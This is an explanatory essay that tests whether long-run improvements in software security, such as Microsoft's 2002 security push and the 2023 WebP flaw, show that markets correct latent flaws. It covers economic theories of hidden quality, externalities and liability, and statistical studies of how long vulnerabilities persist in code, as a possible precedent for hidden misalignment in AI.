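# Whether long-run gains in software security show that markets eventually correct latent flaws

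## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Software security is the protection of computer programs and the data they handle from deliberate misuse. Large programs are released with latent flaws, which are defects that nobody has noticed yet and that have done no visible harm so far. Some of these are vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to break the program's security if they find them. Phones, browsers and operating systems are in several respects much harder to attack in 2026 than they were in 2001, and some people take this as evidence that markets eventually correct latent flaws. If they are right, the lesson might extend to other products with hidden defects, including advanced AI systems.

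### The claim at its strongest

The argument starts with the concession that early software was insecure and that its makers had sound commercial reasons for leaving it so. In the speech *Trustworthy Computing*, Mundie (2002), one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, explained that the company was paid again only when new features persuaded customers to buy again, so it added them as fast as it could. Over some twenty years, many of these features went unused and unmanaged and became a major source of security holes. Anderson (2020), in *Economics*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, adds that companies were racing to dominate the market for operating systems, where the winner stood to gain a fortune. To win, a company needed to attract outside programmers, and security measures made their work harder, so it was rational to ship early and repair later.

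The harm became visible in 2001, when Code Red, a program that spread by itself through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to every Microsoft employee that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security" (full memo in The Register, *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months to train its staff and review the code. Mundie put the extra cost at about $100 million. In some groups, security came to take as much as 40 percent of research and development spending. Anderson reports that later releases of Windows had fewer exploitable vulnerabilities, and that these lasted for less time.

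No court or statute had ordered Microsoft to spend this money. CSIS's *Market Forces and Government Action in Securing Cyberspace* (2000), the report of a meeting of forty specialists at a Washington think tank, noted that software makers were not liable for errors in their products. The US government's *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* (2003) ruled out regulation as a primary tool and looked to the market for "the major impetus".

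In the autumn of 2005, Howard Schmidt, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, used the claim to argue against legal liability for insecure software. Press reports had said that he wanted individual programmers held accountable for insecure code, and the security writer Bruce Schneier replied in a Wired column, *Sue Companies, Not Coders* (2005), that the companies should be liable instead. Schmidt then wrote an essay explaining that he wanted neither. *Howard Schmidt on Software Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2005) quotes its central passage, in which Schmidt opposed liability "as long as we continue to see market forces improve software". He argued that liability would raise costs and stifle innovation, and that companies facing large judgments would cut pay, raise prices or shed staff. He preferred to give developers incentives, better tools and training.

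The words "as long as" make the argument conditional on market forces improving software. If they were not, only the complaint about cost would remain. Schmidt also wrote that developers were under intense pressure to deliver more features on time and under budget, and that few got the time to check their code for vulnerabilities. That pressure was a market force too, which is awkward for his argument. Schneier answered that insecure software still made better business sense than secure software, because much of the cost of a defect fell on people other than the seller (an externality, in economists' language). Both men expected companies to follow profit, but they disagreed about whether profit was leading companies toward secure software in 2005.

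### The life of one vulnerability

A flaw in the image format WebP, which came to light in September 2023, has well-documented dates and brings in most of the vocabulary.

The flaw began as a programming mistake in libwebp, a free library that many programs use to open WebP pictures. Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting webmproject/libwebp package* (2023), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists every version from 0.5.0 until the fix in 1.3.2 as affected. Beer (2025) explains the mechanism in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*. To save space, the format describes a picture with a set of code tables, which the decoder rebuilds in a block of memory. The programmers had worked out the size of that block in advance, and it was big enough for any valid set of tables. But the decoder checked whether a table was valid only after building it, so a malformed picture could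 make it write past the end of the block. The library is written in C, which lacks memory safety, a property of some programming languages that prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not.

The flaw then stayed latent, even though Google had for years run a service that tested open-source libraries, including this part of libwebp, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of randomly altered files to see what breaks. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* (2023) explains why this extensive testing missed the flaw. An attacker had to supply four valid tables, each as large as possible, and then a fifth that was invalid in a very particular way. One wrong bit anywhere made the decoder stop with a harmless error. After the fix, Google wrote a new fuzzer for exactly these routines, but it did not find the flaw either when Isosceles tried it. Isosceles suspects that the most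 likely discoverer was a very persistent person reading the code.

That person, or a customer, turned the flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, discovered the exploit on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington, where it was delivering Pegasus, spyware made by the company NSO Group. It was a zero-day, meaning that no fix was yet available to the public. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) calls the attack an exploit chain, meaning several exploits used in sequence because one alone no longer gives control of the device. Attackers use chains because of the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do after an attacker has taken it over. Apple's messaging app opens attachments inside a sandbox, and in the attack files that Beer examined, the malicious picture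 operated there. When Firefox's developers prepared their own repair, one of them wondered, in Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, whether an attacker would also need a way out of the sandbox "to do any real damage".

The next step was disclosure, in which the finder tells someone about the flaw. Specialists argued for years about whom to tell. Publishing at once puts pressure on the vendor but leaves users exposed until a repair exists, while a vendor told privately may do nothing. According to Anderson, the custom that prevailed is to report in confidence, wait for the patch (the corrected code), and then publish and take the credit. With WebP, this took days. Apple reported the flaw to the WebP team on 6 September. The next day, Apple shipped its own fix for iPhones, Citizen Lab published its findings, and the WebP team posted a first repair. Google released a corrected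 version of Chrome on 12 September. The flaw was also given entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Apple and Google pushed updates to billions of users within days, but when Isosceles published its analysis on 21 September, Android had no official bulletin with the fix, and an unknown number of other programs still contained the old library. A vulnerability that is public and patched but still usable wherever the patch is missing is called an N-day. Attackers use N-days. For example, Beer later received crash logs from phones that someone had targeted through the WebP flaw in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix.

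The stock of flaws is the number of vulnerabilities present in a body of code at a given time, found or not. The WebP patch lowered it by one, but the stock falls over the years only if flaws are removed faster than programmers add new ones. The correction lag is the time from when a class of flaw is publicly understood to when most products in use are protected against it. The WebP flaw was a buffer overflow, which means that it allowed writing past the end of a block of memory. Chrome's users waited six days for a repair, but buffer overflows had been notorious for at least 22 years, since Code Red had used them in 2001.

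### Four claims in one

"Markets eventually corrected software's hidden flaws, so they will correct AI's" contains four separate claims:

1. Security improved.
2. Market incentives caused the improvement.
3. The delay was acceptable.
4. The pattern carries over to AI systems with hidden misalignment, that is, systems that pursue aims or behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Software might have become safer because governments, universities and volunteers fixed the flaws. Companies might have fixed them for profit, but so slowly that the damage in the meantime outweighed the savings from not intervening. And even if markets corrected flaws in web servers tolerably well, that record might be a poor guide to AI if hidden misalignment is harder to detect or leaves less time for repair.

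Schmidt needed only the claims about improvement and its cause, since he was arguing that a process already under way should continue. Anyone who cites software as a precedent for AI needs all four claims. The claim about delay is probably the easiest to overlook, because "eventually" sets no date, but delay worried people from the start. The participants in the CSIS meeting described one future in which market forces made networks secure and another in which those forces were inadequate or too slow. They thought the market would probably provide enough security for ordinary commerce, but doubted that it would secure power grids and other critical systems in time. Mundie conceded something similar two years later. Windows had roughly 400 million active users, the newest and safest versions were still a small share, and Microsoft could not repair every system from the early 1990s that people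 still relied on.

### Two senses of market correction

Market correction means improvement that comes from the self-interest of sellers, buyers, insurers or investors, without the law requiring it. People use the term in two senses, and the record looks quite different under each.

In the narrow sense of market correction, buyers prefer secure products or pay more for them, and sellers of insecure ones lose business. In the broad sense, any profit-driven response counts, such as a platform owner fixing a flaw to protect its reputation. The Gates memo contains both. Gates feared that customers would not adopt Microsoft's new products unless they trusted them, which is the narrow mechanism. He also wrote that the company's reputation had become more vulnerable, since a flaw in one product affected how customers saw all of Microsoft. Concern about reputation can motivate even a firm whose customers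 have no alternative, and by Anderson's account Microsoft had no real competitors at the time.

The WebP repair counts as market correction only in the broad sense. Nobody pays for libwebp, Chrome and Firefox are free, and people don't choose phones by their image decoders. Apple and Google still fixed the flaw within days, plausibly because they were concerned for their platforms. The discovery fits neither sense, because a university laboratory found the flaw while checking the phone of someone at risk.

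The narrow claim is fairly easy to refute, but the broad one risks being too easy to confirm. Companies do most things for profit, so "the market fixed it" can end up meaning only "a company fixed it", which hardly anyone disputes. Market pressure is also hard to separate from government pressure. In the same speech, Mundie warned that governments might use regulation to force the computer industry to improve security, and slow it down in the process. A firm that improves its products to forestall such rules is acting for profit, but under pressure from the state. Laws can also create demand. According to CSIS, two US laws on medical and financial privacy were already driving purchases of security products in 2000. Finally, profit-driven improvements don't always serve the user. Anderson cites the security researcher Peter Gutmann's observation that far more effort went into protecting premium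 video on Windows than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

The two senses also lead to different predictions about other industries. Buyers can correct flaws only if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. For a platform owner to do so, it must have a reputation to lose and the power to change products already in use, and people must be able to trace the harm back to it. Evidence that one mechanism worked in software is therefore not evidence that the other would work elsewhere.

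### Why no single number measures security

A week after the Gates memo, Schneier and Shostack (2002) pointed out in *Results, Not Resolutions* that progress in trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress towards a performance goal or through a list of features. Speed can be measured in standard units, but security depends on the product, who is attacking it, and what its users have installed and entrusted to it. Each available measure reflects only some of these factors.

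The number of entries in the CVE list measures disclosure, so it rises when more people search for flaws or report them, even if the software is no worse. A single flaw can also receive several numbers. Apple and Google each assigned one to the WebP flaw, and a third, NIST's *CVE-2023-5129*, was rejected as a duplicate. Entries also differ enormously in importance. Anderson notes that of the thousands of known vulnerabilities, only dozens a year appear in the ready-made attack kits that criminals use. Microsoft found a similar imbalance in ordinary crashes, where, by Mundie's figures, 1 percent of the defects caused half of all reported failures. The effect on users can therefore depend more on which defects a company removes than on how many.

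Another measure of security is how difficult or expensive an attack is. If attackers need a chain of exploits where one used to be enough, or pay a million dollars for a way into an iPhone, the phone has presumably become harder to break into. But a high price may also mean that buyers have become richer or more numerous, and prices are a much better measure of security for the best-defended products than for an old server that nobody has updated.

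Harm is what people ultimately care about, and it is the hardest of these to measure. The public estimates of computer crime that CSIS collected in 2000 ranged from $265 million to $15 billion for a single year, and some included stolen laptops and music downloaded from Napster. Victims often kept quiet to protect their reputations. Even a perfect total would depend on the number of criminals and the amount of money and business that had moved online, as well as on software quality, so losses can grow while every product gets safer. Anderson warns that records of flaws, attacks and crime correlate only partially and that the data are generally noisy.

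## Economic theory: when sellers profit from fixing hidden flaws

Because every measure of security is noisy, it helps to know beforehand what pattern each explanation predicts. Much of the economic argument goes back to a conference talk in December 2001. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives make computers insecure at least as much as bad engineering does. About 17 people attended, as Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics*, but the talk helped to found a new academic field. Anderson's main claims were that buyers cannot see security, that software markets reward whoever ships first, and that those who could prevent harm often do not pay for it.

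### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

The claim about buyers rests on the used-car model in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 troublesome ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a $3,000 car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, although some buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they could trust.

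Hahn and Layne-Farrar (2006) point out in *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, a study that Microsoft partly funded, that the lemons analogy has to be adjusted to compare whole products, because every copy of a program is identical. Suppose one maker of word processors spends an extra year hunting for vulnerabilities and a rival does not. If customers cannot tell the two programs apart, the careful firm cannot charge for the extra work and will probably skip it next time.

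Used-car dealers now offer warranties, and Carfax sells vehicle histories. Software has had its own schemes for telling good products from bad. Under the Orange Book of 1985, the US government itself evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays for the evaluation, and Anderson objected that vendors would shop around for the least demanding laboratory. Hahn and Layne-Farrar are more hopeful about ratings and think private ones are generally better than official ones. But one private laboratory they cite, which tested banking software, had certified only one product in its first three years.

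The Orange Book also failed, for a reason the lemons model does not explain. According to a National Research Council report that Hahn and Layne-Farrar quote, the government demanded secure systems and industry built them, but agencies then refused to buy them because they were slower and did less. These buyers chose features over security even though they had reliable information.

Another objection is that sellers may also lack information. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argued that in security neither side knows enough to make a rational decision. In *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, Grigg (2010) suggested directly to Anderson that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. For latent flaws, Grigg seems to be right. A dishonest car dealer conceals a known defect, whereas the programmers who maintained the WebP library did not know about theirs, even after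 years of automated testing. Forcing sellers to disclose what they know would expose concealed lemons but not undiscovered flaws, which someone needs a reason to look for.

### Shipping first and leaving the bill to others

The race to dominate a market weakens sellers' reason to fix hidden flaws before release. Anderson traced this race to three features of information technology. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, so it can be rational to ship early and repair flaws later.

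Switching costs also protect the winner. A customer who would have to spend $1,000 to move to a competitor will put up with nearly $1,000 worth of extra insecurity before leaving. After the race, the dominant firm can afford to improve its product but has less need to.

The claim about who pays came from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. The epidemics eventually ended the European banks' complacency, which supports the optimists, but customers carried much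 of the risk in the meantime.

Attackers use infected computers to flood websites with traffic, and the economist Hal Varian found the same problem among the owners of those computers. As Anderson reported Varian's argument, people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to keep them from being used to attack Amazon.

In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier (2007) applied this reasoning to software vendors. A vendor compares the costs of security (more developers, fewer features, a later release) with its own costs from insecurity, which are mainly patches, some bad press and perhaps a few lost sales. It leaves out what customers lose in attacks and what they spend on security products and consultants. Customers cannot easily punish the vendor, because they may have no alternative, be unable to afford to switch, or be unable to tell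 a secure product from one that is only advertised as secure.

Schneier proposed making vendors legally liable for part of the damage, along with the attacker, the author of the attack tool and the owner of the network. He conceded that vendors would pass the cost on in higher prices, but argued that users already pay for insecurity and would do better to pay to fix it.

### A fix that costs 10 million dollars

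Hahn and Layne-Farrar write the seller's or user's choice as an inequality. A business that does not invest in security suffers a loss *L* with probability *p*, plus an administrative cost *C*, for example from lawsuits. Spending *X* reduces the probability to *q*. The business invests if

*pL + pC > X + qL + qC*,

which is the same as (*p* − *q*)(*L* + *C*) > *X*. In words, the expected loss that the investment prevents must exceed its price. Everything depends on whose losses go into *L*.

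Suppose a fix costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, of which the vendor bears 10 percent. The vendor would spend $10 million to save $5 million, so it leaves the flaw unfixed, and everyone else bears the other $45 million in expected harm. If one party bore both the cost of the fix and all of the harm, it would fix the flaw and come out $40 million ahead.

| Situation | Vendor's expected cost of leaving the flaw | Cost of the fix | Vendor's choice |
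|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5m | $10m | Leave it |
| Vendor bears 25 percent of the harm, for instance because it now runs the software as a service | $12.5m | $10m | Fix |
| Courts make the vendor repay a fifth of other people's losses | $14m | $10m | Fix |
| Buyers can see the flaw, and the vendor would lose $6m of profit on sales | $11m | $10m | Fix |
| A new tool makes the repair cheaper | $5m | $4m | Fix |
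| Original 10 percent share, but only a one in ten chance that anyone finds the flaw | $0.5m | $10m | Leave it |
| Full liability, but only a one in twenty chance that anyone traces the harm to the vendor | $2.5m | $10m | Leave it |

The vendor would fix the flaw if its share of the harm rose above 20 percent, or if the fix cost less than $5 million. Making the flaw visible to buyers solves the lemons problem, but it is a less reliable way to get the flaw fixed. Buyers will pay only to avoid harm to themselves, so the externality remains. If $42 million of the outside harm falls on people who aren't customers, fully informed customers would pay at most $3 million more for the repaired version, and the vendor still would not fix it.

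A small chance of discovery can mean that nobody is likely to find the flaw, in which case it may do no harm. If the chance is one in ten, the expected harm is only $5 million, and even a vendor that bore all of it would be right not to spend $10 million on a fix. But a small chance of discovery can also mean that attackers are using the flaw without being noticed. The expected harm is then still $50 million, while the vendor pays only if someone traces the harm to its product. If the odds of that are one in twenty, courts would have to award more than $200 million, four times the harm, when the harm was traced to make the fix worthwhile for the vendor. Ordinary liability covers only the damage done, so it is weakest against flaws that do harm while staying hidden.

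Most of the $10 million is also the cost of finding flaws. Hahn and Layne-Farrar cite an estimate that fixing a bug costs about $24,000 in early testing and $160,000 after release, which suggests that early repair saves a lot of money. They also cite the legal scholar Keith Hylton's reply that finding a flaw is the hard part, since any competent programmer can fix it once someone has identified it.

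Anderson used a hypothetical program to show how little searching for bugs may achieve. The program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is roughly 1 percent. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10 percent, an arithmetic error that does not affect the argument.) Removing flaws one at a time gives little protection when there are so many. A single change that removes a whole class of them, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), could give much more, and Anderson listed this as one possible solution.

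### The case that the market copes

Dourado (2012) calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from an externality. The working paper, *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, comes from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. By Dourado's definition, a market fails only when people miss a trade that would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. Some harm is therefore efficient. If the repair in the example cost $60 million, society would do better to live with the flaw.

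Dourado then gives several reasons why markets may deal with an externality unaided. The simplest comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and a fence costs less than the damage, the two will agree to build one, whoever is legally liable. Such agreements require clear property rights and low bargaining costs. Economists long cited beekeepers and apple growers as a case of market failure, until one economist investigated and found that growers routinely pay for pollination.

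The victims in the example could likewise pay the vendor $6 million for the repair and gain $39 million. But there may be millions of victims, and unlike the apple growers, who could see the bees, they cannot bargain over a flaw that nobody knows about.

When bargaining is too expensive, one firm may take both sides' interests into account. Harbour owners could profit from a lighthouse because it brought in ships that paid fees. A bar owner weighs the interests of smokers against those of non-smokers, since both are customers. Dourado applies this reasoning to internet providers, whose infected customers slow down everyone else's connection. It applies at least as well to software platforms. Apple had a reason to care about a flaw in the WebP library, which it did not write, because the flaw made iPhones unsafe.

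Dourado's argument is weakest where it infers what is efficient from what firms do. Dourado reasons that because providers left infected customers connected, they "must believe" that their customers preferred this. This assumes that the market works, which is what the argument is supposed to show. A provider also has little reason to consider the damage to a website outside its network. Dourado replies that such websites may be able to protect themselves most cheaply, as a Georgian newspaper did in 2008 when it moved to Google's servers during an attack. That is a good answer for floods of traffic, but a poor one for a secret flaw, which the victim cannot see.

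Informal rules can also substitute for law. Security staff at different internet providers know one another, pass on complaints and expect a quick response, and a provider that tolerates abuse may end up on a blacklist. Dourado takes this evidence from interviews by Michel van Eeten and Johannes Bauer, but they concluded that infected machines were a serious externality. The arrangement depends on repeated dealings and visible misconduct, conditions that are absent when product flaws are hidden.

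The remaining reason is that an externality matters only if it affects the next decision, which economists call the margin. A power company loses so much in a blackout that it may already take every worthwhile precaution for its own sake. Counting the public's benefit too would then change nothing. As evidence that firms take security seriously, Dourado cites surveys, including one in which 71 percent of 12,840 executives called a greater focus on data protection an important priority.

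Such answers cannot show whether firms spend enough on security, as Dourado concedes when discussing security budgets. They also come from firms that use software, and Schneier counts those firms' security spending among the costs that vendors pass on. In the worked example, the externality does affect the next decision, because the vendor rejects the $10 million fix precisely when most of the benefit would go to others.

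Still, Dourado reasonably challenges critics of the market to name cost-effective precautions that firms neglect. If regulators cannot name any either, a mandate is likely to waste money.

### Failures that affect some buyers more than others

Hahn and Layne-Farrar find the arguments about hidden quality and externalities persuasive, but doubt that they apply equally to everyone. Large companies can hire specialists, negotiate special contract terms and disconnect their vital systems from public networks, while consumers and small firms usually cannot. Careful users can protect themselves from most, but not all, of the harm that careless users cause, because attackers may use a careless person's computer to take down a website that others rely on.

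They also doubt that users who ignore patches necessarily undervalue security. If 5 percent of the roughly 5,500 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2002 affected a company, they calculate that one administrator would need about nine full working days to read about those and another 34 to install the patches. Ignoring the minor ones could be sensible for users, though this doesn't excuse the vendors whose flaws created the work.

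Hahn and Layne-Farrar saw promises of better security from Microsoft, Oracle, Sun and Novell as a sign that bad press had become expensive, and they suggested that patience might be the best remedy for some users and products. But promises are weak evidence, and the economists acknowledged that it might be too soon to tell whether the market had failed.

They took a middle position on liability. If vendors paid for all the damage, users and internet providers would have less reason to be careful. They were willing to consider a rule under which a developer pays only for damage between the first attack and the first patch. This rule rewards quick repair, but it could encourage vendors to release untested patches, and it gives them less reason to search for flaws than full liability would. They thought that government measures, like private ones, should prevent more loss than they cost.

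They most favoured better reporting of breaches. In 2012 Anderson described how US disclosure laws had helped create a market for insurance. A company that loses the data of five million customers and has to write to all of them faces a bill large enough to interest insurers. In this case, the private market needed a law to make breaches visible.

### Selling the flaws themselves

Paying people also gives them a reason to look for flaws. According to Anderson, two start-ups were already trading in vulnerabilities in 2002. Such firms bought reports from people who found flaws and passed the information to subscribers, who could protect themselves. The established alternative was CERT, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, which relied on unpaid volunteers to report flaws and then warned the public.

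In 2005 Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang compared the two arrangements mathematically in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*. They found that an unregulated market almost always left society worse off than the passive clearing house, even though payment attracts more reports. A subscription is worth more when non-subscribers are in danger, so the firm gains by letting information leak to people who may use it in attacks. When they assumed that the firm did not leak information, the outcome improved, and a regulated market could beat the clearing house under certain conditions.

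The result depends on the intermediary benefiting when other people are at risk. A vendor that buys reports about its own product, by contrast, wants the flaw fixed. Hahn and Layne-Farrar recommended such bounties because the vendor can match the reward to the seriousness of the flaw and pays only for useful reports. Brokers who sell exploits to attackers want the flaw to remain, because their exploits lose value once anyone fixes it.

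### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Where and when flaws should get fixed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lemons model of Akerlof | In products whose security buyers can judge, and which then sell better | Large improvements that buyers could not see, or buyers who ignore reliable ratings |
| Grigg on ignorance | Erratically, because sellers cannot tell which of their products are safe | Sellers who can predict their own products' failures |
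| Anderson on network effects | After a firm has won its market, with each new kind of product starting out insecure | New firms that give up speed for security and win |
| Schneier on externalities | Where the seller bears the harm, and sooner after the law shifts costs to it | Steady repair of flaws that hurt only strangers, without legal pressure |
| Dourado on market solutions | Wherever a fix is worth more than it costs, without compulsion | Cheap, effective precautions that firms neglected for years |
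| Hahn and Layne-Farrar on uneven failure | For large customers first, then for consumers as ratings, insurance and automatic tools spread | Consumers whose products improve first, or large customers left exposed |
| Kannan and Telang on vulnerability markets | Where warnings reach everyone, or where the buyer cannot profit from a leak | Unregulated subscription services that leave non-subscribers safer |

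Some evidence will fit several rows. If a dominant platform owner improves its product without being legally required to, Anderson can say that the race was over, and Dourado can say that the owner was protecting the value of its platform. Flaws that mainly hurt people other than the seller's customers are a better test, as are changes that come soon after a new liability or reporting rule.

The theories also imply different interpretations of delay. If a class of flaw survives for twenty years, Dourado's theory implies that the delay may be efficient if earlier repair would have cost more than the harm it prevented. Schneier's implies that vendors may have saved money at their customers' expense during those years. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing the cost of earlier repair, the size of the harm and the length of the delay, and none of the theories provides these figures.

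## Statistical studies of how long flaws stay in code

The length of a delay is the easiest to estimate of the figures needed to judge it. Since 2004, several groups of researchers have worked out when flaws entered widely used programs and when somebody found them. If market pressure, or anything else, is correcting latent flaws, old code should gradually run out of them. The AI searches of 2026 have made these studies out of date, but the studies cover most of the period in which markets are supposed to have corrected latent flaws.

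### How researchers date a flaw

The most careful method is to identify the faulty lines from the repair, then use a complete record of the project's changes to trace them back to the version that introduced them. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) did this by hand for an entire operating system, choosing the earliest possible date when in doubt.

A quicker method is to look up the earliest affected version listed in a vulnerability database and use its release date as the date the flaw was introduced. The WebP entry is a record of this kind. Many entries are wrong, however. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, reviewed several hundred and concluded that an entry with only one affected version is almost always a mistake, usually because someone recorded the current version and ignored the older ones. This makes flaws look younger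 than they are. Flaws can also look older than they are when an entry lists "version X and before", which includes every earlier version whether or not it had the flaw.

Neither method can date a flaw that nobody has found, so measured lifetimes are best read as minimums. Suppose a program ships with 1,000 flaws, and each year people find a tenth of those that remain. Half of the flaws will last longer than 6.6 years. But a researcher who studies the program after five years will know of only about 410 flaws, none of which lasted more than five years. The median lifetime of those 410 is 2.2 years, a third of the true median.

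### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the effort that went into finding flaws was doing any good. Publishing a flaw leads to N-day attacks, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the finder keeps quiet, a criminal may rediscover the flaw, with probability *p*, and exploit it in secret for a while at an extra cost *C*<sub>priv</sub> before it becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

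*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If a program has so many flaws that years of searching barely reduce their number, then *p* is close to zero and publishing flaws does more harm than good. The argument therefore depends on whether searching substantially reduces the number of flaws.

Rescorla examined 1,391 datable flaws in widely used programs, drawn from a US government database, to see whether the rate of discovery declined over time. He first followed four products (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) from their release. None showed a significant decline except at the very end of the record, where the data were unreliable. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerates depletion, the estimated half-life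 of a flaw was about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

The model did not favor publishing flaws even if their number was slowly being depleted. If people discount future harm by 3 percent a year, publication would be justified only if a flaw that criminals found first did about 12 percent more damage than one published immediately, which Rescorla thought unlikely. This conclusion applies more to publication than to repair, because Rescorla noted that a vendor who could fix flaws without revealing them might still benefit.

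These results are weak evidence that searching for flaws is useless. The four products had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, so only a steep decline would have been detectable, and Rescorla described the data as in bad shape.

Ozment and Schechter tried to improve on earlier work by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if the supply of flaws wasn't shrinking even in this system, it presumably wasn't shrinking in less carefully developed ones either. They followed fifteen releases from May 1998 to November 2005 and dated 140 flaws, 87 of which were already present in the first release. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But the old flaws were long-lived, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

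They also tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted acceptably. That model estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws by the end of the study. This implies about 129 original flaws, with some 40 still undiscovered after seven and a half years. If so, the median lifetime of all the original flaws was probably closer to 4.5 years than to 2.6. An earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had been more optimistic, but Ozment later added a note that the larger data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly than first estimated.

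OpenBSD is good evidence that depletion is possible, but it was chosen because the project is unusually careful, so a decline there does not imply one elsewhere. It is also weak evidence about markets, since the project gives its system away. The result does seem to have lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the analysis to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

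### Why other studies found no decline

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested economists' common assumption that each further investment in security yields less than the one before. If this held for software flaws, fixes should become rarer as the remaining flaws get harder to find and repair. They matched 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's products, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache server, to the code changes that fixed the flaws.

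Mozilla's repairs fell by 93 percent, from about 1.4 a day to less than 0.1. This is weak evidence that flaws were running out, because Mozilla's developers were moving their work to a different repository at the time, and changes of every kind dwindled in the old one. Repairs to the Apache web server stayed roughly constant from 2007, and repairs to Tomcat increased. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that easily fixable flaws were not running out yet. Their measure is crude because they counted code changes rather than flaws, and a single Mozilla advisory, a catch-all for crashes, took 85 changes.

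Neuhaus and Plattner also explained why their result need not contradict the one for OpenBSD. The decline that Ozment and Schechter found concerned flaws that were in the code in 1998, and the number of those can only shrink. Neuhaus and Plattner also counted flaws added later, so a steady rate of repair may mean that programmers add new flaws as fast as they fix old ones.

This explanation does not work for Debian, a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of software packages. Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *M-STAR*, examined Debian 7, a stable release from May 2013. Stable releases receive security fixes but few new features, so few new flaws should enter them. Yet the number of flaws reported each quarter rose until the end of the data in November 2017. (For about a year in the middle, the counts may include flaws that affected only the next release.)

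The same researchers checked whether newly reported flaws in popular programs had been introduced in new versions, and found that most were older flaws that nobody had noticed. Of the 93 flaws reported in version 7 of the web programming language PHP between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 were also in version 5. The results were similar for OpenJDK, a version of the Java platform. Of 38 flaws reported in version 8 during six months of 2017, 36 were also in version 7 and 31 were also in version 6, which had entered Debian in 2008.

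The PHP figures also suggest that the number of flaws reported depends strongly on how much people search for them. People reported about four flaws a quarter in version 5 before version 7 appeared, and about ten a quarter afterwards. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that the launch may have drawn bug hunters, who then found flaws that the two versions shared. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of flaws in open-source and closed-source software and concluded that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the quality of the code did.

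If the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people search, it can rise while the number remaining in the code falls, and a drop in reports may mean only that people have lost interest. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged this problem, since vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched or how skilled they were. The studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. The number of remaining flaws seems to have fallen in OpenBSD, where a security-minded team worked on code that changed slowly. For most other software, the counts before 2026 cannot show whether it was falling.

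### Lifetimes of four years and more

Flaw lifetimes are less sensitive than flaw counts to how many flaws a project chooses to report. Blessing and colleagues studied cryptographic libraries, the shared code that encrypts web traffic, which should be a favourable case because so much depends on them. The researchers could date 201 flaws in three libraries, from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patch. The median lifetime was 4.18 years overall, but it was 1.65 years for GnuTLS, 4.14 for OpenSSL and 12.43 for Mozilla's NSS. Some of the difference may come from record-keeping, since the researchers had to estimate by hand which versions of NSS were affected.

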